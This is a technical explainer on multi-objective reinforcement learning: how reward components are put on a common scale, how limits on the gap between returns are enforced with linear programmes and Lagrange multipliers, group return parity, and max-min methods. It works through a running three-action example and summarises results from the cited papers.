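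Options that the agent never chooses can also change the result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't use B, but removing B while keeping zero as the starting point lowers component 2's best possible return from 4 to 3. The agent then takes A 41% of the time, and component 2's return drops from 2.07 to 1.76. Adding a useless option can change the result too. If the agent could also take an action D that gives (−10, 0), which A, B and C all dominate, component 1's range would double, each unit of it would count for half as much, and the action with the highest scaled sum would change from C to B. Dhillon and Mertens quote Arrow's remark that comparisons between people based only on their preferences have to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (the fourth condition in the list above).

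**Variance.** The second scale divides by the standard deviation σ_k of the component's returns across the options. Adding D makes the sum switch to B here too. The scale also depends on how many similar options the designer lists, since a second copy of A would raise σ for component 1 from 4.19 to 4.38. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, extend the method to sequences of decisions. Let Q_k(s, a) be the return on component k after taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy from then on. They compute the variance of Q_k across the actions in each state, and then average it over the states the agent visits:

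σ_k² = E_s[ average over a of (Q_k(s, a) − μ_k(s))² ]

Here μ_k(s) is the average of Q_k over the actions in state s. Averaging over states lets a component have more influence in some decisions than in others. If each state had its own σ_k, then in a choice between two actions, every component whose Q_k values differed would have scaled values of +1 and −1, however large or small the difference. Some methods for training language models normalise each reward separately in a related way.

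**Baseline.** A designer can instead measure each component's gain over a reference policy, such as current practice or doing nothing. Bargaining theorists often use the outcome that follows if the parties fail to agree, and Moulin treats it as a firm lower limit when a party can walk away. A baseline sets each component's zero point but not its unit, so A still has the highest sum. It does change the results of rules that compare levels across components. C's original returns are equal across components, but its return on component 1 is below the random baseline.

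The choice of baseline can also be manipulated to favor a component. Under the max-min rule or the Nash product, raising a component's baseline reduces its measured gain, so the rule gives it more priority. If the designer measures component 2 from 1 instead of 0, the max-min choice moves from (3, 3) to (2.25, 3.25). A baseline can entrench an unfair starting point as well. If the baseline is current practice and current practice is A, no policy can help component 2 without pushing component 1 below its baseline.

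People can also set a target for each component, the level they consider good enough. This makes the value judgement explicit, but adding up the ratios to target still rewards overshooting. For example, A totals 2.5 despite scoring zero on component 2, while C totals 1.75. Penalising only the shortfall, max(0, target_k − J_k), removes that reward. A simpler rule counts the components below target, which requires no comparison of levels or units beyond the targets themselves.

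Setting targets requires some knowledge of what the agent can achieve. In the example, the agent can achieve 4 or 3 alone but not both together, and the best it can do is 91% of both. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that designers often can't say in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. An advocate for one component can also gain by demanding a higher target for it.

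### Limiting influence on the policy

Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid a common reward scale. In their method, the designer sets a limit κ_k on how far each component k may move the policy in one training step, without deciding what that component's rewards are worth. They measure movement by KL divergence, an average of the log ratio between new and old action probabilities, which is zero when the policy stays the same.

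For each component, the algorithm looks for the action probabilities q_k that give the highest average Q_k while staying within κ_k of the current policy π. The solution is

q_k(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Q_k(s, a)/η_k),

where the algorithm computes η_k from κ_k. A smaller η_k shifts more probability to the component's preferred actions. If someone multiplies the component's rewards by 20, η_k also grows by a factor of 20 and q_k doesn't change. The algorithm then fits a single new policy to all the q_k together, with a further limit on the total change.

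When the limits κ_k are small, this is close to variance scaling. The KL divergence of q_k from π is then about σ_k²/(2η_k²), where σ_k here is the standard deviation of Q_k over the current policy's actions. Setting this divergence equal to κ_k gives η_k ≈ σ_k/√(2κ_k). Each step therefore changes the policy roughly as a weighted sum of the Q_k would, with weights √(2κ_k)/σ_k. These weights change with σ_k during training, so nobody has to guess the size of the rewards beforehand.

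Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested the method on a single decision with three actions and two components. When the components' rewards were on similar scales, the method learned much the same policies as a weighted sum, whether the aim was to favour one component or treat both equally. They then multiplied the first component's rewards by 20. The weighted sum switched to that component's best action even when its weight was 0.1 and the other's was 0.9, while the new method's policies stayed the same.

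In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. On the same summary score as in the Deep Sea Treasure experiments, the new method's policies covered 18% more area than those from weighted sums. When the energy penalty was ten times larger, they covered about 2.7 times as much area as the weighted-sum policies, which no longer included fast runners. On a real robot arm that had to insert a peg gently, the new method improved both components throughout training, while weighted sums concentrated on one at first, though each setting had only one training run. However, on a task of imitating human movement, where the components mostly agreed, weighted sums covered about 13% more area. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the extra policies gave one component too much or too little priority.

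None of this bounds the gap between components. Two components with equal κ_k have similar influence on each update, but one may have much more room to improve than the other. The designer still has to check the returns and adjust the limits, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that trying many settings takes substantial resources.

### Letting reward functions vote

Ecoffet and Lehman consider an agent whose designers don't know which moral theory is correct. Each theory has its own reward function and a *credence*, the probability the designers assign to that theory. A utilitarian reward might count all harms, while a rule-based reward counts only harms the agent itself causes, and there may be no way to convert units of one into units of the other. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore require that a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards.

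The first method, Nash voting, uses a separate learner for each theory and gives every learner the same budget at the start of each run. At each step, the learners spend part of their budgets on votes for or against the available actions. The algorithm weights each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and adds them up, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The learners train against one another, ideally until none can do better by changing only its own votes.

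This removes the scale problem but makes compromise difficult. In one test, a runaway trolley is heading for X people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a large man into its path.

| Reward function | Do nothing | Divert | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −X | −2 | −1 |
| Rule-based | 0 | −1 | −4 |

Diverting the trolley is the compromise, much like C in the running example. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it. Each learner used its whole budget to get its favourite action, so the theory with slightly more credence determined the choice. In a simpler version with two actions, the theory with the higher credence determined the choice regardless of how many people were on the track. The stakes affected the outcome once each run contained two such decisions, because the learners then saved some of their budgets for the second.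 Training was often unstable.

The second method, variance voting, replaces strategic votes with each theory's actual Q-values, divided by σ_k and weighted by credence. With this method, the agent diverted the trolley when the credences were similar, and more readily as X grew. But once the σ_k stop changing, the method is a weighted sum, so it can still neglect a component when the exchange rate along the frontier is constant.

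Variance voting is also sensitive to irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the rule-based one, to the two-action problem. The agent never took it, but in many cases it stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing instead, because the extra action increased the spread of the utilitarian values and so reduced the weight of that theory's other preferences. Nash voting was unaffected. Ecoffet and Lehman expect that no algorithm will have every desirable property, because Arrow's theorem implies that any deterministic voting method must lack at least one. They suggest that a common scale may be difficult but not impossible to find, and that researchers could infer one from what human experts would do in particular cases.

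## How is a limit on the gap written and enforced?

Once the components share a scale, a designer can choose the largest acceptable gap, ε, and look for the policy with the highest total return that stays within it:

maximise J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + J_K(π)

subject to |J_i(π) − J_j(π)| ≤ ε for every pair of components i and j.

Limiting the gap makes the problem a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises one return while keeping others below fixed limits. Most applications concern safety, and the limited return is then a cost such as energy use. A gap fits the same form because, when both returns come from the same policy, their difference J₁ − J₂ is that policy's return on the reward r₁ − r₂. Two components therefore need two ordinary limits, one on the return from r₁ − r₂ and one on the return from r₂ − r₁.

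### A linear programme over visits

If the world is small and its transition probabilities are known, a linear programme gives the exact answer. Its unknowns are visit frequencies instead of action probabilities. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t), summed over all steps t.

The return on component k is then the sum of x(s, a)·r_k(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in x. (It is not linear in the action probabilities, because an early action changes which states come later.) The frequencies cannot be negative, and for every state s′ they must satisfy

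Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ₀(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a)·x(s, a).

In words, visits to s′ equal starts in s′ plus discounted arrivals. Any x that meets these conditions comes from a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

K components form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and limiting the absolute difference between the returns in each pair takes two inequalities. Fewer are needed if we add two unknowns, an upper bound u and a lower bound l on all the returns, and require l ≤ J_k ≤ u for every k and u − l ≤ ε. For ten components, this takes 21 inequalities instead of 90.

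The running example has one state and one step, so the frequencies are the probabilities of the three actions. The programme maximises 10x_A + 4x_B + 6x_C while keeping |10x_A − 4x_B| at or below ε. For any ε up to 10, the best policy takes A with probability ε/10 and C otherwise. Its returns are (3 + 0.7ε, 3 − 0.3ε), which total 6 + 0.4ε.

| ε | Probability of A | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
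| 0 | 0 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (4.4, 2.4) | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | (6.5, 1.5) | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | (10, 0) | 10 |

The solution does not include action B. Taking B with probability b would let the agent take A more often without breaking the limit, but the total would still fall by 0.4b.

The best policy usually randomises. At ε = 5, a deterministic agent can choose only B or C, so its best total is 6, compared with 8 for an agent that randomises. With two components and a positive ε, some best policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. This is because a linear programme always has an optimal solution with no more positive unknowns than constraints that hold exactly, and only one side of the gap limit can hold exactly at a time.

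A designer who doesn't know what ε to choose can start by finding the range of possible gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2023), which studies policies for encouraging people to take up a service, does this by maximising and then minimising the signed gap over all policies. In the running example, J₁ − J₂ ranges from −4 to 10, so a limit of 10 or more has no effect and any smaller limit is achievable. If it ranged from 2 to 7, no policy could meet a limit below 2.

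### Ratios, relative spread and floors

A designer could limit quantities other than the difference between returns. The table gives the best policy in the running example under each of four alternatives.

| Limit | Returns | Total | Form in the visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at most 2 | (4.4, 2.4) | 6.8 | linear |
| Neither return more than twice the other | (4.62, 2.31) | 6.92 | linear |
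| Coefficient of variation at most 1/3 | (4.62, 2.31) | 6.92 | linear for two components, convex for more |
| Each return at least 2 | (5.33, 2) | 7.33 | linear |

A limit on the ratio, like the relative measures of spread, is unsuitable for negative returns. It also lets the gap widen as returns grow, so it treats (20, 10) the same as (2, 1). For two components with positive returns, the coefficient of variation is the gap divided by the sum, so limiting it to 1/3 is equivalent to limiting the ratio to 2. With many components, the coefficient of variation can miss a neglected one, as can the standard deviation and the Gini index.

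A limit on the gap is harder to enforce when each component is a ratio. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) divides the benefit each group receives over time by that group's need over time, and limits the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates. A constrained Markov decision process can only limit sums of rewards, and the difference between two ratios is not a sum of rewards, so the method computes the gradient of the constraint directly.

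All of these limits apply to totals and ignore timing. For example, two components that give reward on alternate steps can pass a tight gap limit even though they differ at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead requires parity at each step. Its example is a lender whose approval rate must be the same for two groups every time it makes decisions, either among all applicants or among the qualified ones. The lender sees applicants' features but not whether they are qualified. The resulting optimisation problem has quadratic constraints and is intractable in general, so Deng and colleagues solve relaxed versions with commercial software.

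A floor is the simplest limit because it compares each component with a number rather than with the other components. In the running example, a floor of 1.5 on both components gives the same policy as ε = 5. No policy can meet a common floor above 3, the value the max-min rule finds.

### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Most agents learn in worlds that are too large for a linear programme, with transition probabilities that nobody knows. The usual approach is to charge the agent a price for the gap. Suppose component 1 is ahead, as it is under action A. With a price λ ≥ 0, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, the agent maximises

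J₁ + J₂ − λ(J₁ − J₂ − ε) = (1 − λ)J₁ + (1 + λ)J₂ + λε.

For any fixed λ this is a weighted sum plus a constant, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it. The *primal-dual method* adjusts the price by repeating three steps:

1. Train the policy on the reward (1 − λ)r₁ + (1 + λ)r₂.
2. Estimate the returns J₁ and J₂ that the policy now earns.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J₁ − J₂ − ε)), where η is a small step size.

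While the gap exceeds ε, the multiplier rises and weight moves from the leading component to the lagging one. When the gap is below ε, the multiplier falls. A second multiplier does the same when component 2 leads. In practice, the policy gets only a few updates between changes to the multipliers. Engineers also use multipliers to cap reward-model scores when they train language models.

In the running example with ε = 5 and η = 0.03, the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and the agent chooses A. The gap is 10, which is 5 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. After three rounds it is 0.45. The agent now prefers C, whose gap is 0, and the multiplier drops back to 0.30. That makes A best again, and from then on the agent alternates between A and C and never settles on the policy with a gap of 5.

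The correct multiplier is 0.4, which is also how much the total rises for each unit added to ε. It makes the weights 0.6 and 1.4, the same proportions (0.30 to 0.70) at which A and C tied under a plain weighted sum. A, C and every mixture of them score 6 before the constant is added, so the agent has no reason to choose the mixture it needs over the others. Below 0.4, A alone scores highest, and just above 0.4, C alone does.

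Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple problem in which no linear combination of the rewards induces the desired policy, so neither fixed penalties nor the classical primal-dual method can be relied on to find it.

One remedy is to keep the policy from every round and pick one at random for each run. Over the first 100 rounds above, the agent chooses A 51 times and C 49 times, so this random choice has an average gap of 5.1. The excess of 0.1 comes from the first rounds and fades as training continues. Using only the last round's policy would give a gap of either 10 or 0.

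Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the oscillation part of the agent's behaviour. Their policy takes the multipliers as input alongside the state, and the multipliers keep changing after training while the agent acts. The agent favours whichever component has fallen behind so far, and they prove that its actions then follow the optimal policy.

Another remedy adds a quadratic penalty, (c/2)(J₁ − J₂ − ε)², which penalizes large departures from the limit disproportionately and breaks the tie. Along the edge from C to A, the total is 6 plus 0.4 times the gap, so the agent's best gap becomes ε + (0.4 − λ)/c. With ε = 5, c = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the gap is 9 in the first round. The update λ + c(J₁ − J₂ − ε) then raises λ to 0.4, and the gap in the second round is exactly 5. This method requires a learner that can represent random policies, because the penalty applies to average returns and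 no deterministic policy here has a gap of 5.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a penalty to stabilise training in a harder case, where safety limits apply in every state and a neural network produces a separate multiplier for each. Without the penalty, the network can set multipliers too high for safe states that resemble dangerous ones, or lose the right multiplier for a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting it.

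Limits can also be enforced without multipliers. In *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025), the agent checks the limits before each update. If all of them hold within a small tolerance, it takes a step that improves its objectives while limiting conflict between them. Otherwise, it ignores the objectives for that step and works only on reducing the violation. The final policy is picked at random from those that passed the check. For small environments, Gu and colleagues prove that the average violation stays within a tolerance that shrinks as training gets longer.

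Gu and colleagues compared their method with LP3, an earlier algorithm that uses multipliers, on a simulated humanoid with a cost limit of 1.5. Their agent scored about 600 for moving left and at least 400 for moving forward, while LP3 scored around 400 and 300. To limit a gap instead, the designer would enter r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₁ as the costs, but they did not test this.

### Parity between groups of people

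Most research on gap limits compares groups of people instead of reward components. In *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced return parity for two groups, such as younger and older users of a recommender system. Each group has its own Markov decision process. The two processes share states, actions and a discount factor, but may differ in where people start, how they respond to actions and what rewards result. A pair of policies, one per group, satisfies *ε-return parity* if the groups' returns differ by at most ε. The aim is to maximise the average return, weighted by group size, within that limit.

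Parity may be impossible. In Chi and colleagues' example, one group starts in a state that gives a reward of c(1 − γ) at every step, the other starts in a state that gives no reward, and no action leads out of either state. The gap in return is therefore c whatever policies the groups follow. Where parity is possible, it lowers overall return, and Chi and colleagues interpret the multipliers as the "per unit cost" of parity.

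They also prove an upper bound on the gap:

gap ≤ (D_reward + R·D_policy + D_visits)/(1 − γ).

D_reward is the largest difference between the groups' rewards for the same state and action. R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, D_policy is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and D_visits measures how differently the groups are distributed over the states. If both returns come from one policy in one world, D_policy and D_visits are zero, and the bound reduces to D_reward/(1 − γ), the same as for two reward components.

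Chi and colleagues assume that the groups' rewards are roughly equal and train one shared policy, which leaves only D_visits to reduce. Their algorithm alternates between ordinary value learning and alignment updates, which make the network represent the two groups' visited states more similarly. Each alignment update changes how the network represents the group with the higher return, to avoid harming the other group. The designer controls the trade-off by choosing how often to run these updates, not by setting ε.

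The tests of alignment used recommender systems simulated from two public datasets, one with about a million film ratings and the other with just over a million book ratings. In the film tests, one group's data was cut to a tenth to imitate a minority. The system made 32 recommendations to each user, and a fifth of the users were held out for testing. Over five repetitions per setting, more frequent alignment reduced the gap in every case but also reduced the overall return. This is a weaker result than the abstract's mention of maintaining performance suggests. Visiting similar states is enough to keep the gap between groups small, but it isn't necessary. When the groups do best in different states, alignment therefore loses return that a direct limit on the gap might have kept.

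Chi and colleagues tried constrained policy optimisation, an existing method for constrained problems, but its training did not converge. They suspect this is because the method is designed for constraints that depend only on states and actions. With separate groups, the limit for one group depends on the other group's current return, which keeps changing.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, handle the absolute value in the limit by updating one group's policy at a time and holding the other groups' returns fixed. If the other group's return is currently J̄, the limit becomes two ordinary constraints, and the updated group's return must be at least J̄ − ε and at most J̄ + ε. Song and colleagues concede that updating the groups in turn may miss the best solution. If ε = 0 and both groups have a return of 3, neither return can change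 on its own, even if both could reach 5.

The limit applies to every pair of groups on each of several tasks. It doesn't compare one task with another, so a group could do very well on one task and very badly on another as long as the other groups did the same. The tasks therefore don't need a common scale, but the limit would not stop a single agent's reward components from drifting apart.

For small worlds with episodes of fixed length, Song and colleagues guarantee, with a probability that the designer chooses, that the limit holds in every training episode. The algorithm computes a pessimistic estimate of each gap by subtracting a low estimate of one group's return from a high estimate of the other's, and it only uses policies for which this estimate is within ε. The agent must begin with a policy whose gap is known to be at most ε₀, where ε₀ is less than ε, and it falls back on that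 policy while its other estimates are too uncertain. The bound on the total return lost during learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Its main term is divided by ε − ε₀, so the bound is much weaker when ε₀ is close to ε.

In a seven-state test world, a method that limited the gap on only one task met the limit there but broke it badly on a second, closely related task. Song and colleagues then tried a version with neural networks and multipliers, without the guarantee, on six pairs of simulated robots. The two tasks were running forwards and running backwards, and the "groups" were different bodies, such as a standard two-legged runner and one with feet twice as large. The baseline was a single-task method that switched its limit back and forth between the tasks. Compared with this baseline, the new method reduced the larger of the two tasks' violations in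 all six pairs, by 17% (406 to 336, for a four-legged robot and a humanoid) to 58% (392 to 166, for the large-footed runner). Violations of hundreds of points remained, and a comparison between robot bodies is weak evidence about people.

### Separate policies and shared ones

The effect of a gap limit depends on whether the groups share a policy. Suppose each group has its own policy and a single task, and nothing one group receives reduces what is available to the other. Group 1's return can range from 0 to 10, and group 2's from 0 to 4. Without a limit, the best outcome is (10, 4). Limiting the gap to ε = 2 changes it to (6, 4), so group 1 loses 4 and group 2 gains nothing. In this setting, a limit can only lower returns, because each group already gets its best return without one.

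In a single-task problem where each group has its own policy, the limit never benefits the worse-off group at the exact optimum. It may still help that group when policies are learned, for example by directing more training effort to it. The result can also differ with several tasks, because a group's policy can trade performance on one task for performance on another.

When one policy earns all the returns, there is a real trade-off. In the running example, tightening ε from 10 to 0 raises component 2 from 0 to 3. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem of this kind. One agent moves between states, such as neighbourhoods that need disaster relief, and the reward at each step goes to every group to which the current state belongs, so each group's return is one reward component. The paper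 maximises the total return while keeping every group's return at or above a floor α, instead of limiting the gap.

Groups can overlap, and twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as low income or old age, define about a million combined groups. Meeting the floor for each attribute separately doesn't guarantee meeting it for the combinations. Eaton and colleagues treat the multipliers as moves in a game. A *regulator* puts a large fixed weight on the group furthest below the floor, or no weight on any group if all are above it. The *learner* then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the adjusted reward. The output is a random mixture of all the learner's policies.

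For small environments, one version of the method finds an approximately optimal mixture in a time that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups (about 20 for a million groups, in base 2), provided there is a fast procedure for finding the worst-off group. The simpler version tested in the paper is only guaranteed to converge eventually, and convergence can be extremely slow in the worst case. The paper also warns that single policies in the mixture may break the floors badly. It proposes counting only shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy can't make up for a shortfall under another.

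Their experiment uses a small network of nodes in three groups, which give rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without floors, the agent goes to a node in the group with the highest reward and stays there. With a floor of 0.04 per step on each group's reward, all three groups reached the floor after a few rounds. To meet this floor, the agent has to spend at least 40% of its time in the first group and 20% in the second, so its total reward can be at most 0.20 per step instead of 0.30. Raising the floor further lowered the total and brought the three groups' rewards closer together until they were equal.

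### When a gap limit makes every component worse

A gap limit can force the agent to choose an outcome that is worse on every component. Suppose the only choices are (5, 2) and (1, 1). The first has a gap of 3 and the second a gap of 0, so a limit of ε = 0 forces the agent to choose (1, 1), although (5, 2) is better on both components. Philosophers discuss the same problem as the levelling-down objection to equality. Letting the agent choose at random between the two outcomes reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the agent takes (5, 2) with probability ε/3, its expected returns are (1 + 4ε/3, 1 + ε/3), so any reduction of ε below 3 lowers both.

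An algorithm that handles constraints correctly can still choose a policy that is worse on every reward component than one the gap limit excludes. Gu and colleagues aim for a *safe Pareto frontier*, the set of policies that meet the limits and are not dominated by any other policy that meets them. Under a zero gap limit, a policy with rewards (1, 1) is on that frontier because the limit excludes the policy with rewards (5, 2).

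When two components are at the limit and component 1 leads, a multiplier λ above 1 means that a looser limit would help both components. Raising ε slightly raises the gap by the same amount and the total by λ times that amount, so component 2 changes by (λ − 1)/2 for each unit of ε. In the running example λ is 0.4, so component 2 loses 0.3. With (5, 2) and (1, 1), λ is 5/3 and component 2 gains 1/3. A multiplier above 1 also makes the weight 1 − λ negative, so the agent is rewarded for doing worse on component 1. With more than two components, the result is certain to be on the ordinary Pareto frontier if every component's combined weight is positive.

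A designer who sees this warning has several options:

- **Use floors.** A floor of 2 under each component selects (5, 2). Maximising the total above floors can never produce a dominated outcome, because the dominating one would also clear the floors and would have a higher total.
- **Loosen ε.** Solving the problem for a range of values shows where both returns are still rising. Here that continues up to ε = 3, though a limit of 3 may permit more divergence than the designer wants in other situations.
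- **Check for dominated outcomes.** After finding a policy, solve the problem again without the gap limit but with the returns just found as floors. Starting from (1, 1), this finds (5, 2). If the total doesn't rise, the original outcome was not dominated.
- **Cap the multiplier below 1.** Both weights then stay positive, so the agent never gains by lowering a component. The limit becomes a preference that the agent may override.

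*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on healthcare, builds a similar protection into its objective, which aims for consistent outcomes without allowing the best outcomes to get worse.

Eaton and colleagues prefer to drop equality as a target. They argue that maximising the lowest return gives every group more than any solution with equal returns. If everyone receives v, the lowest return is v, so a policy that maximises the lowest return gives everyone at least v. "More" is slightly too strong, since in the running example C is both the equal solution and the max-min one. The argument also applies only to exact equality. With ε = 2, the gap limit gives (4.4, 2.4), which has a higher total than (3, 3), so (3, 3) does not dominate it.

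## What happens when only the worst component is maximised?

A gap limit requires the designer to choose ε. The *max-min rule* doesn't, because it simply makes the lowest return as high as possible:

maximise min(J₁(π), …, J_K(π)) over all policies π.

Maximising the worst component selects C in the running example, with returns of (3, 3). Moving from C towards A lowers component 2 and moving towards B lowers component 1, so every other policy has a lower minimum. The rule also avoids the worst failure of gap limits, because it ranks (5, 2) above (1, 1).

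### When the returns end up equal

If some point on the Pareto frontier gives every component the same return v, that point is a max-min solution. A policy whose lowest return was above v would be better on every component, so the point would not be on the frontier. Park and colleagues call this result the equaliser rule. With two components, the solution lies where the frontier crosses the line J₁ = J₂.

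A designer who wants a different balance can multiply each component by a positive number before taking the minimum. For example, multiplying component 2 by 13/3 moves the solution to (6.5, 1.5), where the scaled component 2 equals component 1 (13/3 × 1.5 = 6.5). Maximising a weighted sum can give that point only when it ties with other points for the highest sum.

The Pareto frontier does not always cross the line where the components' returns are equal. Park and colleagues tested their method in Four-Room, a small maze in which the agent collects two types of item before time runs out. They placed one item of type 1 and three of type 2, so the only Pareto-optimal outcome is to collect them all, for returns of (1, 3). Component 1 cannot exceed 1, and component 2 can rise to 3 without lowering it. This outcome maximises the worst component but leaves a gap of 2. The max-min rule also scores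 (1, 3) and (1, 1) equally, so it can select (1, 1) even though (1, 3) dominates it.

### Searching for the least favourable weights

In a small world with known transition probabilities, a linear programme finds the max-min policy. It uses the same visit frequencies x(s, a) as the programme for gap limits, plus one unknown z for the lowest return:

maximise z, subject to Σ x(s, a)·r_k(s, a) ≥ z for every component k,

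together with the usual equations that balance visits to each state. Every linear programme has a *dual*, a second programme with the same optimal value. Here the dual searches over weights w₁, …, w_K, which are non-negative and add up to 1, and over a value v(s) for each state:

minimise Σ μ₀(s)·v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ Σ_k w_k·r_k(s, a) + γ·Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)·v(s′) for every s and a.

For fixed weights, the smallest v(s) that satisfies these constraints is the best weighted return the agent can get from state s. The dual problem is therefore to find the weights that minimise the best weighted sum, L(w).

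A weighted average of the returns is never below their minimum, so L(w) is at least the max-min value whatever the weights. By duality, some weights bring L(w) down to exactly that value. In the running example, L(w) is 5 at equal weights and falls to its minimum of 3 when the weight on component 1 is between 0.25 and 0.30. C maximises the weighted sum in that range, so an ordinary learner with the right weights finds the max-min policy.

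Correct weights can still lead to an unequal policy. Park and colleagues show this by returning to the one-state problem with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. Here L(w) is smallest at equal weights, where the first two actions both score 1.5 per step and the third scores 1. This minimum equals the max-min return of 1.5 per step. But a learner that takes the highest-scoring action will pick one of the first two and take it every time, so its policy is as unequal as possible and its worst return is 0. Only the 50/50 mixture of those two actions earns 1.5 on both components, and the weighted sum gives it the same score as either action alone.

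Park and colleagues break the tie by rewarding randomness. They add τ times the *entropy* of the agent's action probabilities, a quantity that is 0 for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for given weights is then unique:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q_w(s, a)/τ),

where Q_w(s, a) is the weighted return after taking a in s, including future entropy bonuses. In the one-state problem, the first two actions each get probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2τ))). With τ = 0.1 that is 0.498, the third action gets 0.003, and both components earn about 1.498 per step. As τ shrinks, the policy approaches the exact 50/50 mixture. The entropy term also makes L(w) smooth, where before it had kinks, so an algorithm can follow its slope downhill. Since L(w) is convex, there are no false minima to get stuck in.

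### Park and colleagues' algorithm and tests

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Park and colleagues alternate between learning a policy and adjusting the weights:

1. Train a neural network to estimate Q_w for the current weights.
2. Make 20 copies of the network, and shift the weights slightly and at random for each copy.
3. Give each copy one training step with its own weights, and record its estimate of L.
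4. Fit a straight-line regression of those estimates on the weights. Its coefficients approximate the slope of L.
5. Move the weights a small step downhill, adjust them so that they are non-negative and add up to 1, and train the main network again.

Two learners based on standard deep Q-learning served as baselines. One maximised the average of the components. The other, MDQN, aimed to maximise average welfare, here the lowest component in each run, averaged over runs. In Four-Room, the new method averaged (0.96, 2.88), the first baseline (0.76, 2.56) and MDQN (0.64, 0.60). MDQN did badly because the minimum stays at zero until the agent has found both types of item, which rarely happens early in training. The components don't conflict in this maze, so the result is better evidence about ease of learning than about fairness.

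A simulated crossroads was a better test. The agent chose a traffic-light phase every 30 seconds, and four times as many cars came from the north and south as from the east and west. Each of the four roads had its own reward component, which became more negative as waiting time increased. The worst road's return was −1,455 with the new method, −1,837 with MDQN and −2,397 with the plain average. The standard deviation across roads was 175 with the new method and 937 with the plain average. The new method put 73% of the weight on the two busy roads. When Park and colleagues switched off weight learning, the difference between busy and quiet roads widened again.

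In a third simulation, the agent managed sea otters and the abalone they eat. The max-min method scored 27 for otters and 38 for abalone, MDQN scored 22 and 29, and the plain average scored 4 and 87. The plain average had the largest total, 91 compared with 65 for the max-min method, but left almost no otters.

### Improvements since 2025

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, treat the problem as a game. A learner chooses the policy to raise the weighted sum, and an adversary chooses the weights to lower it. The adversary doesn't need 20 copies of the network, because the slope of L with respect to w_k is just the return on component k under the best policy for the current weights. It updates the weights directly from measured returns:

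new w_k ∝ w_k^β · exp(−(1 − β)·J_k/ν).

ERAM, a method from Byeon and colleagues, gives more weight to components with low returns. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, slows the change in weights, and ν makes the weights more equal. A variant, ARAM, instead shifts weight towards components whose rewards tend to rise and fall with those of the worst one.

The pull towards equality is meant to stop the two players from cycling as each responds to the other. Without it, the policy can keep switching, as it did with a Lagrange multiplier, so only the average of the policies is right. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general result for averages, which holds in suitably convex games, but treats it only as a guiding principle for neural networks. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement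 Learning* (2026) shows the same cycling in a game where each player controls one number, and stops it by keeping successive policies close together.

Byeon and colleagues prove that, in small worlds, ERAM's latest policy also converges, but the proof requires a very large ν. In the running example, ignoring the learner's own entropy bonus, the method ends with a gap of about 0.85ν, and once ν exceeds about 12 the agent takes A, as it would under equal weights. The theorem requires ν to be above 1,000 there, so its guarantee covers settings in which the method hardly differs from a plain sum. ERAM still converged with ν = 0.05 in Byeon and colleagues' own small test worlds, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

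Separate tests used neural networks on three versions of the crossroads. The first has heavier traffic on one axis, the second has less regular traffic, and the third gives each of the 16 lanes its own reward component. The table lists the worst component's return, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | 4 roads | 4 roads, irregular | 16 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
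| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| Train on the worst component only | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| Minimum within each run | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Plain average | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

The 2024 method outperformed the within-run minimum only in the easiest of the three versions. ERAM and ARAM use a different learning algorithm from the 2024 method, so the fairest comparison for them is with training on the worst component only, which uses the same algorithm as they do. ERAM outperformed that baseline in all three versions. It also trained in about a third of the time the 2024 method took, with about 5% of the parameters.

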